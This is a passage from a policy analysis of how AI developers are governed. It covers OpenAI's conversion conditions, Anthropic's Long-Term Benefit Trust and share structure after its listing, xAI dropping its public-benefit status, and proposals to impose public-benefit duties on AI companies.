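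OpenAI may also soon have public stockholders. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company filed for a stock market listing in June 2026, and Stan reports that the filing was confidential. OpenAI had apparently not yet listed when its critics reviewed the agreement in October. A listing would not by itself end the foundation's control, because new investors would not get the foundation's special stock. But they would probably add to the pressure for growth, and anyone with $2 million in shares could sue over the balancing duty. An investor who objected to a costly safety delay would have a weak case, because the charter forbids directors to consider investors' interests in safety decisions.

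### The case that this is stronger than a disclosure law

SB 53 holds a company only to its own safety framework, whereas OpenAI's conditions apply to the decision to release a model. If a test suggested that a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, OpenAI's safety committee could order a delay even if the framework allowed the release, and its members would have to ignore the lost revenue.

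The conditions also apply to models that SB 53 doesn't cover. The committee's authority doesn't depend on training compute, so OpenAI can't avoid it by building smaller models. The committee also oversees development as well as release, so it could order changes to an internal testing environment like the one that failed in July.

A court could also order remedies far larger than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Musk's case shows how much a company could lose when a plaintiff claims that its assets belong to a charitable purpose. If Congress overrode state laws on frontier AI, the conditions on OpenAI's conversion would be more likely to survive than SB 53, because they rest on general charity law and OpenAI's own agreement.

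### The case that it is weaker

SB 53's duties are narrow but mostly clear. If a developer has 15 days to report an incident and takes 30, the Attorney General can prove the violation from the dates. To prove that OpenAI's directors considered something other than the mission, he would need their emails, minutes or testimony, and they could answer that they sincerely believed a quick release would benefit humanity. Because the mission doesn't define how much risk is acceptable or who should bear it, two honest directors could vote in opposite ways on the same test results and both comply.

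Enforcement depends largely on two elected officials, who have other interests to consider. Most of the California agreement's opening recitals concern jobs, growth and OpenAI's ties to the state, and none mentions safety. Bonta still sued OpenAI a year later, but another attorney general might be more patient with a large local employer, and nobody could easily force that official to act. The meetings between OpenAI and the state are not public, so voters would have trouble judging the decision.

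The safety committee's powers are also discretionary, and it can act only on what it knows. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control of its models only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. The power to halt a release could not have stopped an attack that the company had not noticed. A rule requiring developers to monitor their tests, like the one OpenAI asked California to adopt in August, would have addressed that failure more directly.

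The biggest limitation is that the conditions bind only OpenAI. None of the four invented firms would have similar duties, not even firm A, with $20 billion in revenue and a model above SB 53's threshold. Anthropic is a PBC with a trust of its own design, and xAI gave up its public-benefit status, but neither began as a charity whose assets a state could protect. The attorneys general got their conditions because OpenAI had accepted donations for a public purpose and later needed to restructure. A founder who starts an AI company today can avoid this scrutiny by taking investors' money from the beginning.

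## Anthropic, xAI and proposals to make public-benefit duties compulsory

Anthropic and xAI both adopted public-benefit status when no regulator could have required it. Anthropic has kept the status and added a trust that elects part of its board. xAI dropped it in May 2024, about fourteen months after the company was formed. Several proposals would give AI developers less choice about taking on public-benefit duties.

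### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's charter commits the company to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed before listing its shares. A purpose this broad would cover almost any decision that directors could call responsible. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted a structure that would hold directors accountable for balancing profit against this purpose when the stakes were highest.

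Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a five-seat body whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. Unlike most trusts, it serves a purpose rather than particular beneficiaries (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The four in office in October 2026 had made their careers in global health, national security, central banking and physics, and the fifth seat was empty (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026). Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

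The Trust's power comes from a special class of stock, Class T, which elects directors. The Trust began with one of the board's five seats and gained more over time. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees made up a majority of the board.

That majority lasted about a month. One of the Trust's four directors resigned in May, which left three on each side, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the power to break ties. The Trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat, but had not done so by 7 October, when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) analysed the charter.

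### What the stock-market listing changed

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its filing describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
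| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors the Trust does not elect | No |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes certain directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The co-founders own roughly a tenth of the company, based on Lichtenberg's share counts. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave the group with about 2% of the stock and 50.1% of the vote.

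The Trust elects three of the seven directors by itself, and the other stockholders elect three, so the co-founders decide those seats. The Trust nominates the seventh director, but the board's nominating committee must consent, and the founders will probably control that committee (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on the committee under a Nasdaq exemption for companies with a controlling owner (KSL, 2026, *Who controls powerful AI?*). The Trust's majority therefore depends on a director whom the founders can probably block.

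If the trustees decided that a new model was too dangerous to release and the managers disagreed, the trustees could not order a delay, because the filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. They could replace their own three directors with people who favoured a delay, but those three would need a fourth vote, and the Trust can't remove the seventh director without the committee's consent. OpenAI's foundation has more power on paper, since it appoints every director and its safety committee can halt a release directly.

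It is harder to establish who can abolish the Trust. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that stockholders could apparently overrule or end it. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* shows that an earlier version of the charter set alternative thresholds for changing the arrangement, one of them 85% of the voting power, excluding the Trust's. In the charter as amended in September 2026, loops found no way for shareholders to override the Trust without its consent and presumed that any such power was in the unpublished trust agreement.

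Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School see investors' power to remove the trustees as a strength. Gioino (2026) describes their paper, which predates the listing, in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. Fried argues that the arrangement is workable because trustees who know investors can remove them will push the company only so far.

The listing seems to have given the founders much of that power, since public stockholders can't form even a simple majority without them. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees agree. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported a plan to give employees tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. So the employees, who depend on the founders for their jobs, may be the main check on founders who want to end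 the Trust.

The founders' special share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the company that holds it for 90 days. The board then divides into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could not replace all the directors at one annual meeting. The Trust's share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once the founders' share lapses.

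Public-benefit status would also matter more then, because at present the founders can defeat a takeover with their votes alone. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted by Ortutay, gives the example of Twitter, whose directors felt legally bound to accept Elon Musk's high offer whatever they thought of him as an owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could turn down such an offer to protect the company's purpose.

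The listing also makes it much easier for stockholders to sue over the directors' balancing duty, because they now need only $2 million in shares between them instead of 2% of the company. Anyone can buy a share and receive the statement on its public benefit that the company issues every two years. Gadinis expects questions from investors to draw out much more information. Securities law also gives investors a remedy for misleading statements, which public-benefit law doesn't give the public.

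### xAI's short period as a benefit corporation

SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a Nevada state record, dates the formation of X.AI Corp. to 9 March 2023. The company took on public-benefit status that year, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". Unlike Anthropic's purpose, this one is not specific to AI.

Nevada's rules were stricter than Delaware's in one respect. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, xAI had to obtain an outside assessment every year and publish a report on its public impact. It never published a report, according to Dailymotion's summary of a CNBC investigation, but it was a benefit corporation so briefly that it is unlikely to have owed more than one.

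MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* reports that, according to state records, xAI dropped its public-benefit status in May 2024. Nevada's statute follows a model law that requires two-thirds of the votes in each class of stock to drop the status. This requirement may offer little protection in a company with one dominant owner, and xAI does not seem to have published the result of any vote. Delaware also had a two-thirds rule until 2020. A company there can now drop the status with the approval of its board and the holders of a simple majority of its stock, unless its charter requires more.

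Few people outside xAI noticed that it had given up its public benefit status. In May 2025, a year after the repeal, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI as a public benefit corporation, and Musk's lawyer still described it as one in a court filing against OpenAI. LASST, a nonprofit that has since backed California against xAI's lawsuit over training data, found the filings that recorded the change and accused the company of using the status for publicity. xAI did not resume that status when it merged with X.

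After its public-benefit status ended, xAI began running a data centre in Tennessee partly on gas turbines, which drew complaints about pollution. This is weak evidence that the status had restrained the company, because the data centre did not exist while the status applied. The clearest change was that xAI no longer had to report to the public or weigh anyone's interests against its owners'.

### Does the status change what a company does?

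Anthropic's best recent example of acting for public benefit is its decision to postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Dario Amodei announced the decision on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and said no incident had prompted it. A defender of the public-benefit form could point out that Anthropic did this within two weeks of selling shares to investors who presumably wanted the model sooner.

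But the directors of an ordinary corporation could have done the same. Courts rarely second-guess a board that spends six weeks improving a product's security, and better security is worth money to a company that sells to banks and governments. The founders also control the company and have long said they worry about these dangers, so they might have chosen the delay under any charter. Anthropic was also under outside pressure. METR had criticised the evidence in the company's risk report in October, and California had published its recommendations for stricter rules less than two weeks before the announcement.

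The delay may also have required little sacrifice. Smaller-scale research continued, and the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell University, told Ortutay that the real test will come when public benefit becomes costly.

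Anthropic's other decisions don't follow a clear pattern. It loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy under the same charter. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in its October filing, and treated slowing the frontier as something the whole industry must do together. A month later, it delayed a training run unilaterally. If the charter is compatible with all of these decisions, it explains little about any one of them.

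Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is a better candidate. The company put 846.8 million shares into it, about 5% of its stock. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the listing, those shares are worth about $75 billion, a real cost to the other stockholders. Public-benefit status would help directors defend the gift if a stockholder sued. But Anthropic disclosed the gift before the listing, so new investors could allow for it in the price they paid.

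Outside AI, the law professor J. Haskell Murray found in *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015) that fewer than a tenth of the benefit corporations he examined had published the yearly reports their states required. Most were small companies with few outsiders watching, so a listed company would probably do better, but there are few listed benefit corporations to study. They include the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems, all far smaller than Anthropic. Veeva would make a useful before-and-after study, because it listed as a conventional company in 2013 and became a benefit corporation in 2021.

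Public-benefit status may still attract staff and investors who care about the mission, and it gives cautious directors a legal basis for resisting impatient stockholders. But nobody has yet identified a decision at a major AI developer that the directors would probably have made differently without it.

### Proposals to make the duties compulsory

Alexander Oldham, who proposed the California measure with six tests of company scale, filed a second measure on 1 December 2025. ArcaMax calls it the California Public Benefit AI Accountability Act. According to the Attorney General of California's official summary, *Regulates Certain Public Benefit Corporations and Nonprofits Engaged in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it would have created an appointed commission of seven within the state's Department of Justice. AI companies under the commission would have had to show that they benefit the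 public, help workers displaced by AI and reduce the risks of their systems.

The measure would have applied to AI companies that "were incorporated as 'public benefit corporations' or nonprofits under California law". Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware companies, so on a literal reading it would have covered neither. The California Legislative Analyst's Office notes that public-benefit rules apply only to companies that choose the status. A new California startup could therefore have avoided oversight by a commission by incorporating as a conventional corporation.

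The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity proposed a separate initiative aimed at charities. According to Ballotpedia, it would have created a board with power to reverse a charitable research organisation's conversion to a for-profit company, including conversions since the start of 2024, such as OpenAI's. It would also have attached a "charitable encumbrance" to the organisation's assets, requiring anyone who received them to keep using them for the original purpose. CalMatters (2026) reported that the initiatives aimed at nonprofit conversions would have set up a commission able to shut down AI models.

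The broadest precedent is a general corporate governance bill, Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act of 2018. It would have required every American corporation with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue to obtain a federal charter. The charter would have obliged directors to consider workers, customers and communities as well as stockholders, and employees would have elected at least 40% of the board.

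| Proposal | Coverage test | Enforcer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Public Benefit AI Accountability Act | Legal form: California public benefit corporation or nonprofit that develops AI | A new state commission | Cleared to collect signatures on 4 February 2026, but not on the November ballot |
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity's initiative | Charitable origin: research charities, including some that have converted | A new state board | Apparently never reached the ballot |
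| Accountable Capitalism Act | Revenue above $1 billion, in any industry | A new federal office, which could revoke a charter, and stockholders | Never became law |

Oldham's measure received clearance in February (California Secretary of State, 2026) but missed the ballot, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)*. Lack of money is one likely reason. California initiative campaigns cost nearly $8.5 million on average in 2024, according to Ballotpedia, and the coalition had published an open letter asking Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other wealthy people to fund its campaign.

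### Exit, judgement and definition

xAI left its public-benefit duties behind with a shareholder vote and a filing. A developer could escape a state rule on corporate form even more simply, by incorporating elsewhere. California would struggle to follow it, because courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to the duties that directors owe. A California statute telling a Delaware company's directors how to weigh profit against safety would invite a challenge.

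Lawmakers have three ways to limit this. A federal charter, as in Warren's bill, would still apply if an American company moved to another state, though the company could move abroad. A state could regulate what a company does in its territory, whatever its legal form, as SB 53 does. The charitable encumbrance binds the assets, so changing the company's form would not release them, but it doesn't apply to developers such as Anthropic and xAI that never held charitable assets.

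The second difficulty is deciding whether a company has served the public. Suppose a laboratory releases a model that speeds up cancer research but also helps amateurs break into hospital networks. Courts have no agreed method for weighing the benefit against the harm. Kreps adds that people in Silicon Valley may sincerely believe that whatever they build is good for humanity, so testimony about the directors' motives might not help.

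Oldham's measure would have given this judgement to a commission with specified expertise. Its members might understand the technology better than a judge, but they would have had to make the same choice between benefits and harms, with great power over an industry and little guidance. A legislature could instead require specific steps. For example, it could forbid a release until an outside evaluator had tested whether the model could help someone make biological weapons and the board had recorded its reasons for going ahead. A court could check both steps from dated documents. But this would be an ordinary safety rule, and it would work just as well for a company with no public purpose in its charter.

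A law could also require an independent guardian with power over the board, like Anthropic's Trust. Fried and Reiter warn that guardians can defeat their own purpose. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors with authority over the brand's social mission. In 2021 they refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts, lawsuits and sales of Unilever stock by state pension funds followed, and in 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the partner permanent rights. Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, where the board removed Sam Altman and then lost most of its safety-minded members when he returned.

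Two failures are a small sample, and in both cases the guardians lost to an owner or a workforce with more practical power. A statute could give guardians stronger legal backing, for example by making it illegal to override a safety decision without a regulator's consent. But it would also impose guardians on companies whose founders and investors never wanted them, which would make conflict more likely. Fried's concern that an extra layer of approval slows a fast-moving business would apply to every covered company.

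Any compulsory rule has to define an AI developer. If the rule only required directors to consider the public and record their reasons, it could cover every company that offers generative AI, with no size test, because even a tiny firm could comply in an afternoon. But it would add little to what Delaware already requires of companies that choose to become public benefit corporations. A rule that required an independent guardian would need to exempt very small companies, since the requirement would be absurd for a company of three people.

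The tests for deciding which companies a duty covers have the same gaps here. Warren's revenue test would cover supermarkets and airlines but miss firm C, the startup with low sales and a large research budget. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test of AI research spending suits a duty that falls on the board, because it measures the company rather than a single model, but it would still exempt a newcomer that built a dangerous model cheaply.
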